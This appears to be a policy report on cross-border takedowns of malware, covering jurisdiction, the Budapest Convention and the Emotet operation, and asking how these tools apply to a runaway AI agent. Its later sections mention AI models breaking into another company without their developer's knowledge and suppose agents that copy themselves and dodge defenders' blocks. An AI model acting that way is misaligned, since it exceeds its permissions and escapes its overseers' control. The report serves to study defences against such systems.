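# International Cooperation to Take Down Malicious Autonomous Systems That Spread Across Borders

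## How police stop malicious software across borders

People install malicious software, or malware, on computers to steal from or spy on their owners, or to use the machines against others. It often runs on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, while the people who profit from it live in yet another. Because police powers mostly stop at the border, police and prosecutors in several countries have to work together to stop it, usually with private companies. In these joint operations, called takedowns, they seize, redirect or clean the machines the malware depends on. Takedowns date back to at least 2011 and are the nearest existing model for stopping an AI system that runs in many countries with nobody in control of it.

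### Why police may not act on a machine abroad

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to carry them out (enforcement jurisdiction). A state can make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to break into computers on its territory, and can try the intruder if he is found there. But it may not arrest him or switch off his server in another country without that country's consent.

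The distinction goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The court found no general ban on applying a state's laws to acts abroad. But it held that, without a rule permitting it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), by a group of European and Chinese lawyers, finds that the freedom to legislate has since narrowed, while the bar on enforcement still holds. To apply its laws to conduct abroad, a state now needs some link to it, for example that its own citizen did it, that the harm fell on its territory or that the act threatened its vital interests. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations,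 gives two exceptions to the bar on enforcement, which are valid consent from the foreign government and a specific grant of authority under international law. Governments can consent case by case or in advance through a treaty, as the parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime have done for some kinds of data.

Teaching material from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) treats remotely entering a foreign computer without permission as a breach of sovereignty, even when police do it to trace or stop an attack. The African Union (2024) agrees in its common position on cyberspace, and holds that such access is unlawful however little harm it does. It argues that a looser rule would benefit only the states with the technical means to use it.

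Under the same document, a government that knows of an unlawful operation running through computers on its territory must take whatever measures are feasible to halt it. Sending an unhelpful government a precise list of machines therefore has some legal value, since it can then hardly plead ignorance. The African Union reserved its position on the limits on necessity, which could matter in an emergency. Necessity is the plea that a state broke a rule because nothing else would have averted a grave danger.

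In practice, police do not always get a state's consent before searching computers on its territory. When criminals hide a machine's location, police cannot know which state to ask. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant to search any number of computers remotely if technical means conceal their location or if the victims are spread over five or more judicial districts. In *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, Wilde and Landi (2024) report that analysts think rules like this let police treat a machine of unknown location as a domestic one. They add that foreign operations can become customary law if nobody objects to them. In a student law review article, *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, Rosenberg (2023) argues that states have already begun to disregard the consent requirement. He would prefer that the law openly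 grant jurisdiction where an operation has substantial effects at home, on condition that police use the least intrusive means.

Customary international law has probably not changed that much. It requires widespread and consistent practice that states accept as law, and van Benthem and colleagues think it may be too early to say it has changed. The African Union, which has 55 member states, has objected in writing.

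### A small network in five countries

Suppose that 1,000 computers in five countries are infected with the same malware. They form a botnet, a network of infected computers that, without their owners' knowledge, carry out commands from an operator, the person or group that controls the network. In this example, the operator sends commands from one computer, called a command server. Every hour, each infected computer looks up a domain name (a web address in words) to find the command server and checks it for new commands.

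| Country | Infected machines | What else is there | Response to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | The police who open the case | Leads the operation |
| B | 300 | The command server | Acts within days |
| C | 150 | The company that manages the domain name | Acts within days |
| D | 100 | Nothing | Agrees after six months |
| E | 50 | The operator | None |

Only E's police can arrest the operator in E, and E does not answer requests for help, so an arrest has to wait until the operator travels abroad. Even then, the malware would remain on all 1,000 machines, and any accomplice with the passwords could use it.

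Seizing the server is easier. A's police use a 24/7 contact point, an office that treaty parties keep open for urgent requests, to ask B to preserve the server's records. A's prosecutors then request the seizure through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for asking another state to gather evidence or seize property, and B's police collect the machine from its data centre. The infected computers then get no reply until the operator rents another server, perhaps in E, and points the domain name at it.

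Redirecting the traffic deals with this. A court in C orders the company there to point the domain name at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run. All 1,000 infected computers then connect to the sinkhole instead of the operator's server, including the 50 in E, where nobody has touched a machine. The sinkhole also logs each computer's address, so the defenders learn how big the botnet is and whom to warn. The malware stays on the machines, though, and the operator could regain control of them if the defenders let the domain name lapse.

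The last step is disinfection, which means removing the malware from infected machines, often with a remote command. The sinkhole can send this command because the infected machines already contact it for instructions. Courts in A, B and C can authorise this for the 850 machines on their territory. If these states wait six months for D, the total rises to 950. The command would also work on the last 50, but sending it would alter computers in a state that has not agreed, which the African Union considers unlawful even if it only benefits the owners.

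The operation's reach is the share of the system's machines that the participating authorities and companies can stop by law or by technical means, and it depends on the method. Redirection reaches all of the machines, while lawful cleaning reaches 85 per cent immediately and 95 per cent after six months.

All this assumed a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass commands to each other, and each keeps a list of others to contact. B has no command server to seize, and taking over a domain name in C may achieve little. Defenders can still build a sinkhole by adding their own machines' addresses to those lists until the infected machines connect mostly to the sinkhole, but they have to understand the malware's private protocol first.

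The 2011 American operation against Coreflood combined several of these methods. Criminals had used Coreflood, a botnet of more than 2 million computers, to record what victims typed and steal their banking details. As Wilde and Landi recount, the Department of Justice obtained search warrants for command servers in five American states and a warrant to seize 29 domain names, and sued thirteen unnamed defendants. A judge then let the department redirect the botnet's traffic to its own servers and send the infected computers a command that disabled the malware. The operation did not have to wait for an arrest or, because the servers were in the United States, for a foreign government to seize them.

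### Who does what

National police and prosecutors hold the most important powers, which are to search, seize and arrest, with a court's approval where national law requires it. The international agencies help police and prosecutors in different countries use those powers at the same time.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, collects and analyses information from national forces and coordinates their joint operations. Its officers make no arrests. Europol says they have no direct enforcement powers and go into the field only to support operations led by national authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would widen Europol's access to data and involve it earlier in investigations, but leave coercive powers to the member states. Europol's headquarters also houses the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, which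 Europol (2022) describes as permanent and on duty around the clock. Liaison officers from national police forces form its core. Šileris, in *Criminal justice response*, counts 22 participating agencies from 18 countries, seven of them outside the EU.

Eurojust does the corresponding work for prosecutors and judges. Each seizure needs a valid legal basis in its own country, and the seizures have to happen together, or the operator will move whatever is left. Eurojust brings the authorities together beforehand to agree on methods and plan a joint action day. On that day, it can run a coordination centre that directs the action in real time, according to the European Union. It also hosts liaison prosecutors from countries outside the EU and helps to fund joint investigation teams, which authorities of two or more states set up by agreement for a limited time and a single purpose. In January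 2021, Europol and Eurojust coordinated action by eight countries against the botnet Emotet, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

INTERPOL, the worldwide police organisation, passes information and requests between national forces and circulates notices about wanted people. It cannot order an arrest or seize a server, so in the invented network it could deliver A's request to E but could not make E act on it.

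Private companies do much of the technical work, since they see infections on their customers' machines and often know the malware best. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the work was divided in a 2026 operation against a peer-to-peer botnet. The security firm CrowdStrike led the sinkhole operation, authorities in the United States and three European countries acted against domain names, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors malicious activity online, worked with internet providers to find infections and help warn victims. Large firms such as Microsoft also seek their own civil court orders to disable addresses or close accounts.

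Police cannot count on private companies to help. Wilde and Landi found that companies worried about liability if a repair damaged customers' machines, and were frustrated that police seldom gave them feedback on their tips. Eurojust notes that no standard rules govern cooperation between investigators and private firms, which can delay a case.

### When there is no operator to arrest

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using online accounts. A runaway AI agent is one that keeps acting, and may copy itself, while no human operator controls it. An agent that still takes orders from a criminal is not a runaway, because the criminal can stop it. A runaway can arise without any criminal involvement. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, AI models broke into another company without their developer's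 knowledge.

Of the methods police use against malicious software, arrest is the one that would not stop an autonomous agent. Police could still detain whoever started it, and might learn something useful, but the copies would go on running. The lack of an operator is also a legal problem. Some of the people whom Wilde and Landi interviewed doubted whether criminal justice systems, which exist to prosecute, can make prevention their goal when there is no defendant. The Coreflood case did have defendants, thirteen unnamed people. Other interviewees pointed out that several European countries wrote a preventive role into law in the early 2000s, mainly with terrorism in mind, so legislation can close the gap.

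Seizing machines is less effective if each copy of the agent carries its own model, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system. The copies then need no command server, and seizing one machine leaves the others working, much as in a peer-to-peer botnet. An agent that depends on a model hosted by a company is easier to stop, because the company can cut off its access.

A sinkhole works because infected machines must contact a server for instructions, which an agent that makes its own decisions may not need to do. Defenders can still block the connections it relies on, such as those to a cloud provider or payment service, but a capable agent might notice and look for another route. Ordinary malware can switch routes only if its operator has prepared another one.

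If the system had no operator, defenders would have to rely mostly on cleaning infected machines, and they might have no ready-made channel for doing so. They would have to enter each machine or persuade its owner to wipe it. In 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant and removed back doors that a Chinese hacking group had left on Microsoft email servers in the United States. Unlike those back doors, a self-copying agent might move to other machines while the FBI worked. Outside the United States, the FBI would also have needed each government's consent, and this limit on enforcement abroad restricts cleaning more than any other method.

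### How to compare one takedown with another

Police have no standard measure of success, though Wilde and Landi mention hours of lost work, money lost and the number of victims spared. Four simpler facts are more useful for judging whether the same cooperation could stop a runaway agent, and at least some of them are usually public.

The record of an operation should include the time from the first inquiry to the action. In the invented network, police could take down the server within days, but lawfully cleaning 95 per cent of the machines took six months. The record should also list the countries that took part, including those that only carried out a seizure or supplied a piece of evidence. It has to list separately the people, servers and infected machines that stayed out of reach, because an operation can redirect every machine and still leave the operator free in country E.

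It also matters whether the system returned, and how soon. Several botnets have recovered shortly after a takedown. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, quoted by Wilde and Landi, argues that laws against theft have not failed even though some banks still get robbed. This seems fair for botnets, because a network that loses 95 per cent of its machines does much less harm, at least for a while. His argument is less reassuring for software that can copy itself without anyone's help, since the 50 machines in E might be enough for it to start again.

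## The Budapest Convention and its emergency protocol

The main treaty for requests between police forces is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention after the city where it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States also took part in the negotiations because, according to the Council of Europe, the treaty was intended from the start to include countries outside Europe. More than 80 states have joined.

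The convention obliges each party to criminalize certain acts, to give its police certain powers on its own territory, and to help other parties with criminal investigations and proceedings and with gathering electronic evidence. The duty to help does not cover stopping a system merely because it is harmful, so a government that wanted to use the convention against a runaway AI agent would have to start with a criminal case.

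### One request, step by step

Suppose police in country A trace a series of thefts from bank accounts to a rented server in country B. They do not yet know that an AI agent is running on the server. Both countries are parties to the Budapest Convention and have no other treaty with each other on mutual legal assistance.

A's police first call B's 24/7 contact point. Article 35 requires every party to keep one open, with trained staff. The contact point gives technical advice, arranges for data to be preserved, and helps collect evidence and locate suspects. If national law does not let it do these things itself, it must help the right authority do them.

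A next sends B a preservation request under Article 29. The request must name the offence and the data, explain why preservation is necessary, and confirm that A intends to send a formal request for search, seizure or disclosure. B must act quickly and keep the data for at least 60 days. If the formal request arrives in that time, B must keep the data until it decides on that request. B generally cannot insist on dual criminality, the condition that the act be a crime in both countries. Preservation does not stop the agent, because the hosting company can copy the data and leave the server running.

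While carrying out the request, B may discover that the agent's connections passed through a company in country C. Under Article 30, B must then quickly give A enough traffic data to identify that company and the route. Traffic data show a message's origin, destination, time and size, but not its content. A can then send C a preservation request. This chain of requests may lead to the operator of an ordinary botnet, but with a runaway agent it might only lead from one copy to the next. That would help defenders map the copies, but they would need another request for each new country.

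To get the contents of the server, A sends B a formal request under Article 31 to search for, seize and disclose the data. The request normally goes through a central authority, an office each state designates for this purpose, and B carries it out under its own law. B must respond quickly if there is reason to think the data could easily be lost or changed. Under Article 33, A can also ask B to record the server's traffic data in real time, which would show which other machines the agent contacts.

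Article 32 lets A's police obtain data in two ways without B's permission. They may look at publicly available data wherever it is stored. They may also obtain data stored in B if someone with the lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. If the agent had broken into a company's server, that company could probably hand over the files directly. It is less clear who could consent if the agent had rented the server under a false name. The hosting company might be able to, depending on its contract and on B's law. In either case, Article 32 only lets A's police access or receive the data, not delete it.

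Article 26 is useful when the same malware turns up in many countries. It allows a party to share what it has learned in its own investigations without waiting for a request, so A could send each of the other parties a list of infected machines on that party's territory. A can ask them to keep the list confidential, because an operator, or a capable agent, might move if it found out.

Where no other treaty applies, Article 27 lets B refuse the formal request if it considers the offence political, or if it believes that helping would probably harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". B can also refuse on grounds in its own law, and it can postpone its answer to protect its own investigations. It must give reasons, and before refusing it must consider whether it could help in part or on conditions.

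These grounds are broad, and B judges whether they apply. If A thinks B is acting in bad faith, under Article 45 the two governments must negotiate or use other peaceful means. They can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both agree. A party that does not want to help can therefore delay for a long time without leaving the treaty.

### Shutting a system down for another state

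Article 19 requires each party to empower its police to search and seize computers on its territory, copy the data, and "render inaccessible or remove" data on a computer they have searched. The convention's definition of computer data includes programs, so police can remove an agent's code and probably also the file that contains its model.

Police must also be able to extend a search quickly from one computer to another if the second is in the same territory and they can lawfully reach its data from the first. They can order anyone who knows how the system works to give them the information they reasonably need. For an AI agent, this could include an engineer at the company that developed it, if the engineer is in the country.

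How well these powers work depends on the national laws that contain them. The treaty's committee, on which all the parties sit, has assessed how well states have implemented Article 19. In June 2026 it was still urging some of them to report what they had done about its recommendations, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

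No article clearly obliges B to use these powers to shut down a system because A asks. The best argument that B has such a duty combines Articles 19 and 31. Under Article 31, A can ask B to "seize or similarly secure" data. Article 19 uses the same words for a power that B must have under its own law, and lists removing data as part of that power. If the words mean the same in both articles, A can ask B to remove the agent, and B must help "to the widest extent possible".

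But Article 31 mentions only searching, seizing and disclosing, and it leaves out the phrase about removal. Its heading refers to "accessing" stored data. The general duty to assist is also meant for investigations and evidence, so B could reasonably reply that it had met this duty by sending A a copy of the disk. The better reading is that A may ask for removal and B may agree, but B does not break the treaty if it leaves the agent running.

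B's police might still stop the agent by taking the server away as evidence, which would shut down everything running on it. If the agent had copies on 300 machines in B, though, the police would have to seize or clean all 300, and would need legal grounds to search each one.

Parties could amend the convention to add an explicit duty to shut systems down, but an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it. States that want to go further usually negotiate a protocol instead, which binds only those that ratify it.

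### How long mutual legal assistance takes

The treaty's committee assessed mutual legal assistance in 2014 and found that requests typically took about six to 24 months. That figure is twelve years old and should not be taken as current. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries*, a list of the committee's meetings and documents, shows that the committee published a follow-up assessment in 2017. In 2018 the committee produced standard forms for requesting data preservation and subscriber details. The forms may have saved some time, but they do not reduce the backlog in a busy ministry or court.

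The convention allows states to act much faster. In urgent cases, a government can send its request by email, and a judge in one state can write directly to a judge in another, with a copy to the central authorities. Requests can also go through INTERPOL. But the convention sets no deadline for a reply. Its 60- and 90-day periods govern how long data must or may be kept. The seizure itself has no fixed time limit, as long as the state can describe its response as expeditious.

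A six-month delay is a nuisance in a criminal case, but the preserved data will still be there at the end. The delay is far more serious if the system is still running. An agent that moved to a new server once a week would have moved about 26 times in six months, and the police would arrive at a machine it had left long before.

Joint operations avoid some of the delay because prosecutors plan them together and do much of the waiting before the action day. This works well against a botnet whose operator suspects nothing and whose servers stay where they are. A fast-moving agent would force prosecutors to keep revising their list of targets, and possibly to add countries that were not at the first meeting.

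### The Second Additional Protocol

The parties responded to these delays with a Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. Most of it concerns faster access to electronic evidence. It lets authorities ask companies in other countries directly for a domain name's registration details (Article 6) and for subscriber information (Article 7), such as a name, an address and payment details. Even if an agent had opened its accounts under false names, payment details could help investigators find its money.

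Two of the protocol's articles deal with emergencies. Article 9 lets one 24/7 contact point ask another to obtain stored data quickly from a company on its territory, without a formal request for mutual legal assistance. Article 10 speeds up mutual legal assistance. The requesting state explains why there is an emergency, and the other state must have someone available at all hours to respond. Article 10 would probably be more useful against a runaway agent, since a request for mutual legal assistance can cover seizures, whereas Article 9 only covers data.

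Both articles depend on the protocol's definition of an emergency, which is a situation with a significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of a person. This definition fits a kidnapping or a planned attack, but it is a poor fit for many things a runaway agent might do, as these invented cases show.

| What the agent is doing | Danger to people | Does it count as an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
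| Stealing money from bank accounts | None directly | Probably not |
| Running copies of itself on other people's computers | None directly | Probably not |
| Blocking a hospital's access to patient records | Patients may go without treatment | Probably |
| Spreading quickly for no known reason | Unknown | Doubtful, as the risk has to be imminent |

The second and fourth cases are the most worrying. An agent that only takes computing power harms nobody physically, but it can use that power to run more copies, and it is easiest to stop while it has few. By the time it endangers someone's life, it may already be in dozens of countries. A government could argue that a self-copying agent with unknown aims is itself a danger to people's safety. Some states might accept this, but others could fairly answer that a possible future danger is not imminent.

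States can still use the urgent channels in the 2001 convention when there is no emergency, since these do not require a danger to life. These channels mostly speed up the delivery of a request but do little to speed up the response.

Article 12 of the protocol, which also does not require an emergency, would give countries outside Europe a legal basis for joint investigation teams like those that Eurojust supports. Members of these teams can share evidence as they find it, so a team could be a good way to follow an agent through several countries. But its members would have to agree on terms before starting, and it could not act in a country that had not joined.

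None of this applies yet, because the protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. Serbia and Japan ratified in 2023, according to eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Hungary followed in February 2026, and in April the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026) announced the fourth ratification. In August 2026 the Council of Europe counted four ratifications among 52 signatories. A fifth would bring the protocol into force only between the states that had ratified it. The four do not include the United States, Germany or France, where companies run many of the servers an agent might use.

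The committee is still preparing for the protocol. The Council of Europe reports that at its June 2026 meeting, the committee endorsed a standard form for emergency requests under Article 9 and encouraged the 24/7 contact points to consider whether they needed more capacity to handle requests under Articles 9 and 10. The committee also noted that the project that funds much of its work would run out of money by January 2027.

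### Crimes that nobody intended

Cooperation under the convention depends on there being a crime, and Articles 2 to 6 define the crimes most relevant to malicious autonomous systems. They cover breaking into a computer, intercepting private communications, damaging or altering data, seriously hindering a computer's operation, and making or distributing tools for any of these. The duty to criminalise each act applies only when it is "committed intentionally".

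Someone who releases an agent in order to steal intends the break-ins, and remains responsible even if he later loses control of the agent. It is harder to assign responsibility if a developer's model breaks into another company without the developer's knowledge, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026. A court cannot convict the model, and the people who built it may not have intended any intrusion. Article 6 probably does not help, because it covers programs designed or adapted mainly for committing these crimes, and most AI models have many other uses.

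A person who knew that an agent might break into other computers and ran it anyway falls between these two cases. The convention does not define "intentionally", so national law determines whether that person acted with intent. In some countries, foreseeing a result and accepting it counts as intent, while in others it is recklessness, which may not be enough for an offence.

The lack of intent should not prevent a case from starting. When A's police first see the thefts, they have good reason to suspect a human criminal and can open an investigation against persons unknown. They can then send a preservation request, which generally does not require dual criminality. Problems are more likely at the seizure stage, once it is clear that nobody directed the agent. If B requires dual criminality for seizures and sees no crime in what happened, it can refuse.

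States could partly solve this by making it a crime to run a dangerous agent recklessly or without adequate controls. The convention's powers cover any crime committed using a computer, and electronic evidence of any crime, so A's police could use them to investigate the new offence. If B required dual criminality, it would still need a similar offence. States that require dual criminality can also reserve the right to refuse even to preserve data for crimes outside the convention's list. The new law would therefore help more if many countries passed it than if only a few did.

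The committee has already applied the treaty to new kinds of malware without amending it, by issuing guidance notes that explain how the existing articles cover new techniques. Eurojust's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and cross-border access to electronic evidence* (2024) lists thirteen of these notes. The 2013 note on botnets explains that the existing crimes cover them, because adding someone's computer to a botnet involves illegal access to the computer and interference with its data. A similar note could confirm that the crimes apply to people who use AI agents to break into computers, but it could not remove the requirement of intent, because that is in the treaty's text.

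The committee set up a working group on AI, which began work in January 2025. Under the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026), the group studies crimes "committed against and by means of AI systems" and whether current law covers them. This wording treats AI as the target or tool of a human criminal. The group's slides, in the Council of Europe's *T-CY working group on AI* (2025), also include the question of which crimes can be committed "by" AI systems, which is much closer to the problem of an agent that nobody directs.

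The group presented a draft study in June 2026 and was due to deliver the final version in October. Its terms of reference suggest fairly modest results, such as guidance notes and collections of good practice. A separate Council of Europe committee on crime problems has a mandate to draft a legal instrument on criminal liability related to AI, so it is more likely to produce a new rule on who is liable for an agent's actions. But such a rule would mainly determine whom to prosecute. It would help with a takedown only if it also defined a crime that other states could use as the basis for their assistance.

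### The states outside

Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026. According to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), two more states had signed without ratifying, and 13 others had been invited to join. The parties now include countries in every inhabited region, but not China, India or Russia. Foreign police seeking help from those countries have to rely on other treaties, INTERPOL or goodwill.

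China and India would need an invitation to join the convention, because neither is a member of the Council of Europe or helped to negotiate the convention. All 82 existing parties must consent to an invitation, so any one of them could block either country's entry.

Russia was a member of the Council of Europe until 2022 and could have signed the convention at any time before then. It refused mainly because of Article 32, which would let foreign police obtain data stored in Russia if someone with authority over the data consents. The Russian government regards this as a violation of its sovereignty because the police would not have to ask or notify it. The objection has some basis in the text, which allows access "without the authorisation of another Party". However, the consent must be lawful and voluntary, and the article does not permit hacking.

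Russia could not have joined the convention and opted out of Article 32, because the convention allows reservations only to certain articles, and Article 32 is not one of them. Russia later initiated a separate UN treaty on cybercrime, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* describes. A government that objects to a company voluntarily handing over its own files would very probably object more strongly to foreign police deleting an AI agent from computers on its territory.

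## Emotet and Operation Endgame, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, police in eight countries took down the Emotet malware, and in April German police completed the takedown by deleting it from computers around the world. No article of the Budapest Convention clearly provides for such a deletion, and its legality is still disputed. Emotet returned less than seven months after the deletion.

### How Emotet worked

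Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that steals bank account details. Its operators later turned it into a loader, which breaks into a computer and then installs other malware. They sold other criminals access to the infected computers. Buyers included the groups behind the banking trojan TrickBot and the ransomware Ryuk, which locks victims' files until they pay.

An infection usually began with an email that seemed to come from someone the victim knew, with a Word document attached or linked. If the victim enabled the document's macros (small programs stored inside it), the macros installed Emotet, which could then spread to other machines on the same network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, a 2017 infection took down a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district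 more than $1.4 million. The FBI began its investigation when the district called the local field office.

The operators ran Emotet through several layers of command servers. Infected machines contacted the outermost layer, which relayed messages to and from servers further in, so anyone who traced an infected machine's traffic found only a relay. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands, according to Dutch police quoted by Krebs on Security (2021). Separate servers delivered the malware to new victims. Most were ordinary web servers that the operators had hacked, apparently without the owners noticing.

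Estimates of the number of Emotet servers differ widely, probably because people counted different things. Roman Hüssy's public list of botnet controllers included about 98 active Emotet command servers just before the takedown. Eurojust spoke of several hundred servers with various functions. The UK National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) says the agency and its partners took down at least 700.

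The layers protected the operators well against the seizure of individual relays, which were easy to replace. But Emotet, unlike the Sality botnet, had central servers, and infected machines would install any update that came from them.

### From the first inquiry to the takeover

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the cybercrime office of the Frankfurt prosecutors opened their case in August 2018. According to slides from a talk by Bertram at the prosecutors' office, it began with a tip about a server in Brazil that supplied malware to Emotet's victims. Investigators then found Emotet servers in Germany, and the data on them pointed to more servers elsewhere in Europe. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reports that investigators requested data from those countries through mutual legal assistance and used it to find more servers.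 The National Crime Agency worked with its partners for nearly two years to map the network. Police acted 29 months after the German case opened.

They did so on 26 January 2021, in several countries at once. The BKA seized 17 servers in Germany, and at its request police in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others. Investigators in Ukraine also took control of Emotet's infrastructure from one of the suspected operators. The Dutch police put a software update on the two main servers in the Netherlands. Infected machines were already programmed to check for updates, so they downloaded the police file just as they would one from the operators.

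The file quarantined Emotet and changed its settings so that it would contact only a server that police had set up to collect evidence. The server was a sinkhole that police had built from inside the botnet, without needing to take over a domain name. The BKA sent the addresses of infected machines to Germany's information security office, which asked internet providers to warn their customers. National computer emergency teams around the world received similar information.

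The Dutch police said that they and the other countries had to act simultaneously to keep the operators from rebuilding. According to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, a researcher who took part told *Wired* that the investigators had seized all of the operators' backups, and that it would be very hard for Emotet to recover.

Eurojust lists eight participating countries: Canada, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Department of Justice adds Sweden. Many other countries hosted parts of the network. The FBI notified authorities in over 50 countries that hosting companies there had hundreds of addresses that Emotet's operators had compromised.

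Foreign police working with the FBI found on Emotet's servers the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. Over 45,000 of them, less than 3 per cent, were in the United States. A US court order covering only domestic computers, like the one in the Coreflood case, would have left almost all of the botnet untouched.

ASIS International reports two arrests in Ukraine. Ukraine's police said they had identified two citizens who kept the infrastructure running, and Krebs's sources described several arrests in Europe. Security experts generally believe the core group worked from Russia, which took no part in the operation.

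### Why removal took another three months

Emotet stayed on the infected machines after January but was cut off from its operators. Police had sent out a module that uninstalled the malware at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by each computer's own clock. The BKA led this stage, and Europol told the news site SearchSecurity that it was not involved.

SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that a BKA spokesperson, when asked about the delay in removing Emotet, pointed to the agency's January announcement. In it, the BKA explained that it needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let users clean them completely. While Emotet was still running, each machine kept reporting to the police server. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the module for the security firm Malwarebytes, suggest that the delay may also have given system administrators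 time to check for other infections. This makes sense because Emotet was a loader, so finding it on a computer was a good sign that worse malware might be there too. If police had deleted it immediately, many owners would never have known to look.

On 16 April the BKA reported that police had redirected the malware on more than 50,000 systems. The figure of 1.6 million is far higher, but it includes every address that investigators had seen over nine and a half months. Owners had probably cleaned or replaced many of those computers by then, and others may never have downloaded the police file. The removal on 25 April could work only on computers that had downloaded it.

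The module deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet, tried to move the malware's file to a temporary folder, and then closed. Malwarebytes found that the move failed. The mistake seems to have been harmless, but it happened on computers the police had never seen or tested.

The three-month wait was fairly safe because Emotet did little without instructions. With a runaway AI agent, defenders might not have that long to collect evidence.

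### The dispute over changing software abroad

In Germany, critics quickly argued that the BKA had exceeded its powers. The agency had presented the quarantine as a measure of criminal procedure, needed to secure evidence. But changing a program on a victim's computer looks more like preventing a danger, which is mainly the job of the federal states' police forces. Since 2008, Germany's constitutional court has also recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems, so police need a clear legal basis for interfering with them. Nobody had asked the victims for permission to change their computers.

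A later bill in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, would give the BKA and the federal police explicit powers to fend off cyberattacks. The bill suggests that the government found the existing powers unclear, but it does not settle whether the BKA broke the law in 2021. The German think tank interface wants lawmakers to identify the risks, including accidental damage and the spread of police tools, before they expand such powers. Its *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (2021) had already used Emotet as a case study and proposed safeguards that include impact assessments, independent oversight and a way to audit what was done. The risk of damage was real, since Bertram's list of Emotet's German victims includes university hospitals and doctors' surgeries.

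The dispute under international law is about computers outside Germany. BornCity's summary of the BKA's announcement refers only to German victims' systems. However, the Dutch police said their update was for all infected computers, and the Department of Justice said police intended it to reach machines "in the United States and elsewhere".

The defence relies partly on where the police acted. They replaced files on servers in their own countries, and the infected machines then fetched the new file automatically, so no officer had to log in to a victim's computer abroad. The Department of Justice also stressed that the action affected only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' information. The participating governments had presumably agreed to the update on their own territory. The American government clearly knew about it. Hasherezade and Segura point out that the FBI was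 careful to say in its sworn statement that foreign agents, not the FBI, replaced the malware.

The objection is that police wrote the file to change computers in other countries, and knew it would. For the owner of a computer in a country that had not agreed, it makes little difference whether the police entered the machine or waited for it to download their code. The African Union's objection to remote access applies here too. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020), an American law article, adds that officers who enter devices abroad without consent could break the other state's criminal laws.

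The defence is convincing for the countries that took part but much weaker for the others. The FBI's notices to more than 50 governments do little to strengthen it, because they concerned compromised addresses at hosting companies, and notifying a government is not the same as getting its consent. No government is publicly known to have protested, but some may have stayed silent because they were glad to be rid of Emotet. French police were later more cautious with PlugX, a worm its operators had abandoned, and had it removed only in countries that agreed.

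### Emotet's return

On 14 November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, analysts at the German security firm G DATA noticed that computers infected with TrickBot were downloading a new version of Emotet. TrickBot's operators were former customers of Emotet, which had installed TrickBot on its victims' machines for years. Emotet's operators had lost their servers and backups, so they used TrickBot's botnet, which still worked, to start again.

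Police and companies had earlier chances to close this route. In October 2020, Microsoft used trademark law against TrickBot, and U.S. Cyber Command, part of the American military, attacked it at about the same time. Krebs noted in January 2021 that TrickBot had survived both. The police file then disconnected Emotet but left any other malware in place, as the Department of Justice acknowledged. On the day of the announcement, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned victims that TrickBot was still active.

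Rebuilding was also cheap. The National Crime Agency found that over two years the group had moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. If those figures are typical, infrastructure cost the group less than 5 per cent of what it moved through that one platform.

The new Emotet was soon sending spam again. In March 2022, the network company Lumen estimated that the botnet had about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries, which probably made it much smaller than the old one. It stopped sending spam in July 2022, resumed in November, and ran its last known large campaigns in the spring of 2023. It may have declined partly because Microsoft began in 2022 to block macros by default in Office files from the internet. In 2024, police publicly appealed for information about the person they suspect of leading Emotet, who uses the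 alias "Odd".

The takedown therefore gave victims almost ten months of relief and probably weakened Emotet for longer, which is a good result against a criminal business. But the way Emotet returned is a bad sign for stopping an AI agent, because defenders could find every copy of the agent and still miss other software, controlled by someone else, that could reinstall it.

### Operation Endgame

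Since May 2024, many of the same police forces have attacked the wider market for loaders and similar malware in a series of actions called Operation Endgame. Criminals in this market rent malware and infected machines to each other. Fortune (2024) reported that one of the main suspects had earned at least 69 million euros in cryptocurrency by renting out infrastructure for ransomware.

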